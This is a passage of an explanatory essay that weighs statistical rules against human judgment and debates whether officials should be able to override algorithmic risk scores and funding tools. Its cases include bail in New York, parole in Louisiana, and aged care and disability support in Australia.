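Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose two facts, X and Y, are unrelated and on the same scale. One analyst scores people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. They disagree about which fact matters more, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is higher when the facts tend to go together, as prior convictions and missed hearings probably do. This is also why the PSA's developers could round its weights to whole points without losing much accuracy.

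Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them. In one study, pathologists coded nine features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the pathologists' nine codings did predict survival.

### What the reviews counted

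Two later reviews pooled the comparisons. William Grove and colleagues (2000) gathered 136 predictions, mostly from psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was clearly ahead in 63, the two were about level in 65, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in 8. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) gathered 48 predictions and found that the statistical method was ahead in 52%, the two were about level in 38%, and the clinicians were ahead in 10%.

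These counts support the claim that rules are rarely worse than people more firmly than the claim that they are better, since almost half the results in the first review were ties. Where a rule is only as accurate as a person, the argument for it has to be lower cost or greater consistency, and an agency might reasonably prefer the person for other reasons.

Dawes and colleagues observe that in the medical studies that favored doctors over formulas, the doctors had information from examining the patients that the formulas lacked. One scoring system for intensive care patients did worse than a specialist who had taken a history and done a physical examination, though a later version predicted survival better than doctors did. The statistical school's standard remedy is to record any useful information the clinician has that the formula lacks and add it to the formula.

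### The broken leg

This remedy doesn't work for very rare facts, as Meehl knew. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the table and put his chance of going near zero. A statistician couldn't easily add the fact, because the data would include too few professors with broken legs to estimate a weight for it.

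Clinicians liked the example because most of them believed they constantly noticed such exceptions. In a 1957 paper, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?", Meehl gave four reasons why most claimed exceptions differ from a broken leg. A broken leg is an objective fact that others can check. Its connection with staying at home is nearly perfect and supported by vast experience. That connection hardly depends on anything else about the person, since a cast keeps both shy and sociable professors at home. And the prediction requires only common knowledge, not a doubtful theory. A judge's feeling that a defendant "isn't taking this seriously" has none of these four features.

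Tom Weller's hospital stay passes the first test, because the hospital has a record, but it fails the second. The stay explains why he missed a hearing ten months ago, but it doesn't guarantee that he will come to the next one. At New Mexico's rates, discounting the missed hearing raises his estimated chance of appearing from 63% to 83%. That correction is useful, but whether he will appear is still a prediction. A true broken leg in bail court would be a defendant who will be in another county's jail on the hearing date.

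Meehl's rule for overrides follows from the four reasons. Clinicians should use their heads instead of the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". He had also proposed testing any clinician who disagreed, by recording each case the clinician says is different and counting how often the clinician turns out to be right. If the clinician does worse than the table, others should ignore the clinician in future. This is why the 1954 book ends with the words "always the actuary will have the final word".

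Dawes once ran a similar check on his colleagues. Oregon's psychology department had decided to reject applicants below a cutoff without reading their files. For a year, Dawes secretly passed along any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have a special strength that grades and test scores missed. The committee didn't notice, and it rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Each of them was competing with a higher scorer who had a comparable strength.

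Dawes concluded from cases like this that making an exception for an applicant whose talent somebody noticed takes a place from another applicant whose talent nobody looked for. This moral argument is the school's best answer to the ideal of individual justice, but it is weaker in bail court, where a judge can release one person without detaining another.

### When a good reviewer makes things worse

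When exceptions are rare, a caseworker who is good at spotting them can still introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose an agency's rule gives the right answer for 980 of 1,000 people and the wrong one for 20, all because of a fact that isn't in the recorded data. A caseworker reviews every case and corrects 16 of the 20 errors. She also mistakenly believes she has found such a fact in 49 (5%) of the other 980 cases, and changes a right answer to a wrong one each time.

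| | Rule alone | Rule with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's errors left in place | 20 | 4 |
| Right answers overturned | 0 | 49 |
| Total errors | 20 | 53 |

To break even, she could wrongly override only 16 of the 980, or about 1.6%. In general, the reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

w < c × m / (1 − m)

where w is the share of right answers that she overturns, c is the share of the rule's errors that she catches, and m is the share of cases that the rule gets wrong. If exceptions were ten times rarer, the limit would fall to about 0.16%. The caseworker might never find out that she was doing harm. She made 65 overrides, 16 of them were triumphs, and people tend to remember their triumphs. Dawes tells of a formula for psychiatric diagnosis that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using because it made obvious errors. No clinician had ever beaten that formula in a test,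 but its errors were easy to see.

No court has a risk score that is right 98% of the time, so suppose instead that the rule is wrong about 200 of 1,000 people, 20 because of a fact that a reviewer could find and 180 through bad luck that nobody could foresee. The caseworker again catches 16 of the 20 and overrides 5% of the other 980 cases. Those overrides correct 9 of the unforeseeable errors by chance and reverse 40 right answers, so total errors rise from 200 to 215. She would break even if she overrode about 2.6% of the 980. A bad rule therefore leaves a reviewer only slightly more room for mistaken overrides if most of its errors are unforeseeable.

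The calculation changes much more if the errors differ in seriousness. Both tallies give equal weight to a correct answer wrongly overturned and an error left in place. In the first example, the reviewer is worth having if an error left in place does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer (49 divided by 16). That could easily be true in a care agency, if the rule's errors leave disabled people without help and the reviewer's errors give a few people hours of care they could have managed without.

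The 5% is an invented figure, and only field evidence can show how often real overrides go wrong, though some small experiments point the same way. Dawes and colleagues describe one in which researchers told people that a simple rule picked baseball's most valuable player correctly 70% of the time. Following the rule every time would have given 14 right answers. Neither of the two groups averaged that many, and the people who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less.

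### Why averages favor the rule

Recht asks why the statistical side keeps winning and gives a short mathematical answer. Let each person i have recorded data xᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person misses court and 0 if not. A forecaster gives each person a prediction pᵢ, and a formula S(p, y) sets the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all N people:

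average = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

The next step is to sort people into groups with identical recorded data. Under Meehl's terms, everyone in a group must get the same prediction, p(x). Let n(x) be the number of people in the group and q(x) the share of them who miss court. The same average can then be written group by group:

average = Σ (n(x)/N) × [q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p(x), 0)]

Each bracket depends only on one group's outcome rate and the prediction for that group, so the best prediction can be found separately for each group. If the penalty is the squared error, (p − y)², the best prediction is the group's outcome rate, p(x) = q(x).

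Suppose 30 of 100 people with the same record will miss court. Predicting 30% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, while predicting 10% or 50% gives 0.25. Nobody knows the 30% in advance, so the statistician uses the rate among similar people in the past, which works as long as new cases resemble old ones.

Suppose a judge divides the 100 people into two halves and predicts 10% for one and 50% for the other. If the division reflects nothing real, both halves miss court at about 30%, and the judge's penalty is 0.25, worse than the table's. If the judge has noticed something real and the halves do miss court at 10% and 50%, the penalty is 0.17, which beats the table. The derivation doesn't cover this second case, because the judge gives different predictions for people with the same recorded data. A statistician could match the judge by recording whatever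 she noticed and splitting the group the same way. So the proof shows that nobody can beat the group rates using only the recorded facts, but not that those were the right facts to record.

Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of how to measure success determines which procedure is best. He calls Meehl's contest a rigged game because it admits only questions with a few possible answers, machine-readable data and success on average. Under those terms, the statistical method wins almost by definition. Recht doesn't dispute the evidence, which he considers about as robust as any in social science. But he objects that the terms leave out benefits that doctors and judges often weigh and no score counts, and that the person whose case it is cares about that case, not the average.

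The criticism is good, but it doesn't account for the results. The proof concerns the best possible rule, so it gives no reason to expect that a rule using three facts about a prisoner would predict better than an interviewer who had the same facts, the rest of the file and a conversation with the prisoner. The Pennsylvania interviewers were also trying to predict the same outcome the researchers judged them on.

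### The New York bail study

Most of the older comparisons also ignored the problem of selective labels, and looked only at the people whom an employer had hired or a board had released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tried to address this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City.

The researchers had 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the judges and the algorithm were supposed to be predicting the same event. When the researchers report reductions in "crime" in New York, they mostly mean missed court dates. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. The algorithm built a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.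 Its inputs were the current charge, the criminal record, earlier missed hearings and age, and the researchers tested it on cases it had not been trained on.

Judges often released people whom the algorithm rated as very risky. For the riskiest 1%, the algorithm predicted that 62.6% would miss court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. The judges might have known the risk and thought detention too harsh a way to prevent missed hearings. To test this, the researchers compared strict judges with lenient ones. They could do so because the court schedule, not the facts of the case, largely determined which judge a defendant saw.

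The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had ranked people as the algorithm did, all of its additional detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of predicted risk, including the low end.

This design also avoids the selective labels problem when the change being tested is detaining more people, because everyone a lenient judge released has a known outcome. The researchers could start with the lenient judges' releases, simulate detaining more people in order of predicted risk, and count the missed hearings this would have prevented. They found that the algorithm needed about 48% as many additional detentions as the stricter judges to get the same reduction in missed hearings.

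The best-known figures come from a bolder simulation, in which the algorithm ranks everyone and releases some people whom judges had detained. In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimate that this could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The researchers had to guess how detained people would have behaved from the behavior of released people with similar records, and that guess could be too optimistic. For example, if judges detained every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and tattoos predicted trouble, estimates based on the released young defendants would make the detained ones look safer than they were.

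The researchers therefore tried the worst-case assumption that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have detained was certain to miss court. The reduction in missed hearings fell to roughly 14%, more than half its original size, and the reduction in detention fell to roughly 18.5%, a little under half. Most of the gain in the main simulation comes from detaining risky people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are on record.

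The researchers also tested whether judges made good use of unrecorded information. They trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, then released defendants in order of how likely the judges were to release them. This model did better than the judges. If the judges' departures from their usual patterns had reflected useful private knowledge, the model should have done worse. In Harris County, researchers traced magistrates' unexplained rulings to real details in the hearing record. The New York result suggests that a real detail can sway a judge without helping much to predict whether the defendant will return to court.

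These results come from a simulation in which judges always follow the algorithm. They may not carry over to the PSA, which uses fewer facts and a simpler formula, though the researchers found that an ordinary logistic regression also improved on the judges, by a smaller amount.

### Which judges, and which cases

A judge's choices might still be justified by leniency toward the young or by things she knows about the defendants. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test that allows for both. Suppose the people she releases from a high-risk group miss court half the time. Suppose also that the people she detains from a low-risk group could have missed court at most 40% of the time, judging by what happened when more lenient judges released similar people. Then no single view of how bad a missed hearing is can justify both choices, whatever she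 knows about the individuals.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in the same data. At least five of them (20%) failed. The largest failures all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. The judges treated very safe and very risky people too much alike. Every judge passed for defendants in the middle three fifths.

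This finding narrows the case for the rule but does not overturn it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule that replaced these judges only at the extremes would improve on their decisions. Replacing them in every case gave a less certain result. When Rambachan and Ludwig set the harm of an unnecessary detention between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale, the rule did no better than the judges, or did worse, on a cautious reading of the data.

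The test assumes that a judge's preferences depend only on a few recorded facts, such as age and race, so a judge who was more lenient with parents of small children could fail it without having mispredicted anything. Passing it doesn't prove good judgment either, because the test detects only inconsistencies that the data can establish beyond doubt. All the cases also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges may set bail.

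In other studies, people do better than the rule. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) on a court that used the PSA to recommend either release on a signature or cash bail. The PSA's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' decisions, and they called for cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The fault may lie partly in the grid, written by people, that turned scores into cash bail recommendations. But defendants experience the recommendation rather than the score, so the result counts against the system the court was using.

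Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that people recruited online, who saw a short description of each defendant, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this overstates how well people predict, because the participants learned after each answer whether it was right. In later experiments without that feedback, people did considerably worse. Judges rarely get such feedback, so the later experiments are the better guide to how a court works. But the participants were still amateurs given a few tidy facts, so the results can't show how a judge compares with a machine.

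### Where the comparison breaks down

The statistical school's evidence comes from predicting events that either happen or don't. Arkansas's home-care formula instead turned a questionnaire into a number of hours, and no later event could show that the right number for Tammy Dobbs was 56 and not 32. An agency could check whether people with fewer hours went to the hospital more often, but that would test the effect of the hours, not whether the formula had measured need correctly. Without an outcome to count, the formula cannot be called right more often than the nurses it replaced, and the 136 predictions in Grove's review offer it little support.

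Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the law ties that decision to a prediction, and they warn against extending their conclusion to sentencing. A judge who sets a sentence also considers what the offender deserves, whether the punishment will deter others, and remorse, so a tool that predicts reoffending better than the judge is better at only one part of the job.

Even for bail, the rule's advantage depends on past cases resembling future ones, and Recht warns that rules lose accuracy as populations change. Dawes and colleagues answer that statisticians can update a formula whenever they have new outcomes, while few clinicians learn what happened to the people they judged. That is a fair reply, but only for formulas that somebody maintains.

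People also have to agree on what counts as success. The New York results depend on how many times worse it is to jail someone needlessly than to release someone who misses court, and the caseworker's results depend on a similar ratio. Statistics can show what follows from each ratio, but legislators and judges have to choose one. An average also doesn't show who bears the errors. If a tired official makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, they may fall on almost anyone. If a rule makes 20 mistakes because it lacks a particular fact, they fall on the people that fact applies to, and will fall on the same kind of people next year.

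## The view that a person must be able to depart from the rule

Many lawyers, ombudsmen and disability advocates accept that agencies use rules and scores, but they insist that the official handling a case must be able to override the result. They argue that if a rule's errors keep falling on the same kind of people, someone needs the power to stop those errors.

One practical reason is that an official who learns that someone missed a hearing because they were in hospital, or that a clerk typed the wrong birth year, can act before the error does harm. An appeal can correct the same error, but only later, and only for people who know they can appeal and have the energy to do it.

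In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to the Australian Senate, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) use two imaginary laws to explain which decisions most need a person. One law gives a benefit to everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A computer can check the database as well as a clerk can, and faster. The other law gives the benefit only to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. They argue that applying this law takes judgment, and that a program that sorts people into fixed categories will mishandle unusual cases.

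A formula might well predict who will fall into poverty better than a caseworker does on average. The caseworker's advantage is that she can hear about an eviction notice that came this morning. Brennan and colleagues would also let a computer exercise discretion where this clearly benefits the person concerned, which makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval.

People also need to be able to speak to the person deciding their case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York officials could not cut off a family's welfare payments without first offering an in-person hearing. Recipients could already object in writing, but the court found this inadequate because many could not write well enough and because a letter doesn't let its author respond to what the decision-maker seems to find important. An in-person hearing is useless if the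 official conducting it must accept the computer's answer.

This argument holds even if overrides don't make decisions more accurate, because a defendant who has explained herself to a judge and lost has still had a hearing. But if overrides add errors, other people get worse decisions, so anyone who relies on the argument should say how many extra errors they would accept.

The power to override also settles who is responsible. When an official can change the result, leaving it alone is a choice the official must answer for. Without that power, the official can blame the software, and the vendor can blame the agency's instructions.

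English judges worked out a related principle in 1970, when the House of Lords considered a government grant for industrial equipment. Officials refused the grant for any item that cost less than £25, and British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid explained that officials to whom Parliament has given a discretion may follow a firm policy if they stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. On this principle, overrides can be as rare as Meehl wanted, as long as they remain possible. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman, who applied similar reasoning to software and concluded that a system's outputs are unlawful if it stops officials from exercising a discretion that a statute gives them.

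### What the law requires

The Wisconsin court that rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to his COMPAS scores in 2016 attached conditions to the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Every report containing a score must carry written warnings, for example that the vendor keeps its method secret and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk. The court added that letting a score determine a sentence would raise a constitutional problem, because defendants have a right to an individualized sentence. It expected judges to use discretion about each score, and cited guidance that corrections staff should expect to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

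These conditions are hard to enforce because they govern the reasons a judge gives, and a judge swayed mainly by the score can usually find other reasons in the file.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organization can still automate such a decision if the person consents, if a contract requires it, or if a law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the consent and contract exceptions, people have the right to obtain human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. A legislature that authorizes automation has more freedom to choose the safeguards. A separate directive on criminal law enforcement requires safeguards that include at least a right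 to human intervention.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an agency could have a clerk sign whatever the computer produced. The EU Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavorable score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get an explanation from neither company, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything.

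The case concerned private credit, but by the same reasoning a benefits score could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. The court did not specify how often officials would have to depart from a score to avoid this.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (a tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong), and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. Under Article 26, agencies that use a system must give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. High-risk uses include evaluating who qualifies for public benefits and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. The Act, adopted in 2024, scheduled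 these duties to begin for such uses on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

The EU AI Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so the human oversight required by Article 14 might not help someone whose benefits depend on a hand-written formula. Article 22 of the GDPR could, because it covers automated processing of any kind. Both laws rely on people with the power to correct a machine to use that power well, and many researchers doubt that they will.

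### Louisiana's parole score

In 2024, Louisiana removed human discretion from the first step of its parole process. The risk score involved is called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it about a decade ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. They wanted to identify the prisoners who most needed counseling, therapy and job training. The parole process began to take account of the scores in 2018.

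Under the 2024 law, only prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk can have a parole hearing. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some were already ineligible for parole. A high rating was supposed to bring prisoners more help, but it now prevents them from asking for release. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to rule out so many prisoners automatically.

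Calvin Alexander is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offenses, had learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and was due to appear before the parole board in September 2024. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. TIGER relies mostly on facts from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. Alexander had once violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and nothing he did in prison could change his rating.

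Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years on drug and gun charges, and the state had revoked his parole twice. His warden told the board that Allen had worked hard to overcome his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member, Alvin Roche', asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

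Allen's story shows what a hearing allows a prisoner to present, but it does not show that hearings improve predictions, or that TIGER was wrong about him and the board was right. If 40 of every 100 people with his rating reoffend, the other 60 do not, and Allen could be one of the 60 even if the board had no skill at finding them.

The state could run a better test, because for six years board members saw the scores and could depart from them. If the people they paroled despite moderate ratings reoffended much less often than those ratings predicted, the members probably learned something useful at the hearings.

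Alexander's disabilities seem closer to Meehl's broken leg than Allen's hard work does, because anyone can verify them. But they don't meet Meehl's standard, because they don't make a violation nearly impossible when a person can violate parole just by drinking. A board would still want to weigh them, but the law doesn't let anyone do so.

Louisiana paroled an average of 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. The score explains only part of this drop. The law also requires a unanimous board vote and a longer clean disciplinary record, and Governor Jeff Landry appointed five new members to the seven-member board. Between August 1 and December 13, the state canceled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores, or about 16 a month. Even if all those hearings would have ended in release, they would account for only 16 of the 26 fewer paroles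 a month. The true share could be higher, because the count leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date.

The bill's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, said that so many unrealistic petitions reached the board that the most deserving prisoners were not getting priority. A score is a fast way to screen applications, but the board's own reports show that the number of cases it heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Governor Landry had a different reason for wanting change, calling early release a slap in the face to crime victims. If the aim was fewer releases, the drop in paroles is what the law's supporters wanted. The legislature openly pursued that aim for crimes committed after August 1, 2024, by abolishing parole for nearly all of them. For people already in prison it used a risk score, which makes a policy of fewer releases look like a finding about each prisoner.

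Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law may violate the US Constitution's ban on retroactive increases in punishment. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago pointed out that courts have traditionally treated the opportunity for parole as part of the sentence. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the Supreme Court asked whether a change in parole rules creates a significant risk that people already sentenced will spend longer in prison, so the number of canceled hearings would be relevant evidence. The Loomis case's argument about individualized sentences would probably help less, because the Court held in 1979 that the Constitution itself gives prisoners no right to early release.

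### Australia's aged-care tool

In Australia, a trained assessor meets every older person who applies for government-funded help at home and enters information about them into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a program the government introduced in July 2024. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another rates how urgently they need help. Assessors cannot change either result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). They still help prepare the support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits the algorithms set, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

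In *Senate Speech*, opposition senator Scarr (2026) traced the ban on overrides to page 37 of a user guide for assessors. The guide cites one of the official aged-care rules, but Scarr pointed out that this rule doesn't mention overriding.

By March 2026, the government had received 834 requests to review the tool's results, according to Brennan and colleagues. Aged Care Guide reports the outcomes of some requests. Applicants withdrew 215, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers affirmed 92 results and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of the 224 they ruled on. This shows that many of the complaints had merit, but it isn't the tool's error rate, because people mostly ask for a review when they think a result is wrong.

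Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so 150 mistakes would be less than 0.1% of a year's work, but that counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reported.

Nobody knows the real error rate. An article in Aged Care Insite notes that no studies have checked how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. It also argues that the tool is prone to error because it combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own error rate. That argument is weaker, since errors in separate questionnaires can partly cancel out when a formula combines them.

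On 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool. He found that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had administered it unreasonably and had not adequately explained to the public how an assessor's answers lead to a result. The department had also not checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. Orange City Life quotes Anderson's view that the department may still not understand key parts of the legal framework it created.

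Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier government scheme whose automated system miscalculated people's debts. The commission had called for public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, clear ways to seek review, and a body to audit such decisions.

The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the funding algorithm. Anderson said the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

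The most important of Anderson's 10 recommendations is to change the law so that the officials who make these decisions can override the tool's result when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. His investigation gives good reason to distrust the department's assurances. But it did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong, so it gives no evidence that assessors would make better decisions than the algorithms.

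One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The algorithm may have underrated her need, or it may have ranked her correctly in a queue that was too long for everyone. The department could learn more by having assessors record the result they would choose before they see the tool's result, then sending a sample of the disagreements to independent clinicians.

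Without waiting for such a test, the Senate passed a bill in mid-2026 to restore the override, though the governing Labor Party opposed it. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, then promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In late November 2026, a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The committee also extended its inquiry until November 2027.

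### The reasons for a ban on overrides

The department's main argument is that a standard method is fairer to applicants because it shares out limited funding consistently. The disagreements among Harris County's magistrates support the worry behind this argument. If assessors could change results, older people with similar needs might get different amounts of care, and families who know how to press their case might do best.

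The Senate's bill would make this problem worse in one respect, because it would let assessors override the tool only when they think it has underestimated someone's needs. Such overrides can only raise spending or move people up the queue. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, so moving one person up would often make someone else wait longer. Dawes made the same point about applicants to graduate school. But money may not be the main constraint at the moment. One member of parliament calculated that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, and Rae blamed a lack of capacity among providers.

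An agency can also protect consistency without banning overrides. It could allow them only for stated reasons, as the guidance for the PSA recommends, and publish how often each office makes them. If one office overrode the tool five times as often as another, the agency would know to investigate the difference.

Speed is a weaker reason for the ban. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. But the assessor has to spend time gathering the information anyway, and letting them correct the result at the end would add little to that time. A rule saves much more time when it replaces the whole process, as it can with routine claims.

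### The disability scheme

Australia's new disability law comes closer to that kind of automation. It overhauls the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed the law on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The power to automate decisions took effect on 27 August, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the advocacy group People with Disability Australia (PWDA).

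The law allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme to have computer programs make decisions, including some that call for discretion. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. Under the safeguards described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive must publish a procedure before a program can make a decision that involves judgment. The procedure must list particular circumstances and state whether each always leads to a yes or a no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and every other case goes to a person.

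In the department's example, the program approves a claim for assistive equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Otherwise, a human decides the claim.

This design is better than the aged-care tool's because it provides for cases outside its list, whereas the aged-care algorithms give every applicant a result that the assessor must accept. But the program can refer a case to a person only on the basis of facts it receives. Suppose a procedure refuses any claim for a second shower chair within two years, and a flood destroyed the claimant's first one. The record shows two claims in two years, which matches a listed circumstance, so the program refuses the claim and no person looks at it.

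The law lets the chief executive replace a program's decision, for instance when the program lacked relevant information, and backdate the new decision so that the person loses nothing. People also keep their existing rights of review.

Brennan and colleagues object that the chief executive cannot delegate this power to staff. Every request would have to go through one office, and nothing obliges the chief executive to consider it. The law also treats each automated decision as the chief executive's own, which makes the chief executive formally responsible for cases they may never have heard of.

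The government accepted some changes to the bill before it passed. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent reviewer will examine the law's effects in 2029.

From April 2027, the agency will gradually move participants to a new system for setting budgets, in which a trained assessor interviews them and the results help determine their funding. The government has not yet settled many of the details. Brennan and colleagues cite reports that staff will not be able to amend the budgets produced by the assessment tool, I-CAN, and can only request a new assessment with different inputs. An appeal tribunal might likewise be able to order a new assessment but not change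 the budget itself. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN is not an automated system because trained assessors will carry out the assessments. Trained assessors also carry out the aged-care assessments, and they cannot change the results.

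## The view that human review gives false assurance

The Australian senators who voted to restore the aged-care override assumed that assessors who can correct the tool will generally do so when it is wrong. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, disagrees. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that the evidence shows people are bad at noticing an algorithm's mistakes, and that laws that rely on them to do so cause harm by making bad tools look safe.

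Green collected 41 documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. They are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about criminal justice risk scores or a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The maker of COMPAS, for example, encourages staff to override a score when their professional judgment differs. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word, but together they call for a reviewer who can disagree with the tool, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without relying on the tool's answer.

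Green thinks all three approaches fail. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions don't cover bail scores or child welfare tools, because a person already makes the final decision. Officials with discretion often use it badly. London police checking live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate, and judges in several American jurisdictions have detained people despite recommendations to release them. On meaningful involvement, Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check.

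He also expects human review to fail for a general reason, which he takes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This is a good argument about reviewers who have the same information as the tool. It applies much less to a caseworker who has just heard about an eviction notice, because she can correct the tool without being the better forecaster.

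Green's second complaint is that oversight rules give false assurance to people other than the reviewers. The Wisconsin court that decided Eric Loomis's case had worries about risk scores but allowed them because judges have discretion. It upheld his sentence partly because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge, and if it may, the court's worries still stand. A court could avoid this dilemma by letting scores influence sentences within limits, but this one did not say how much influence it would accept.

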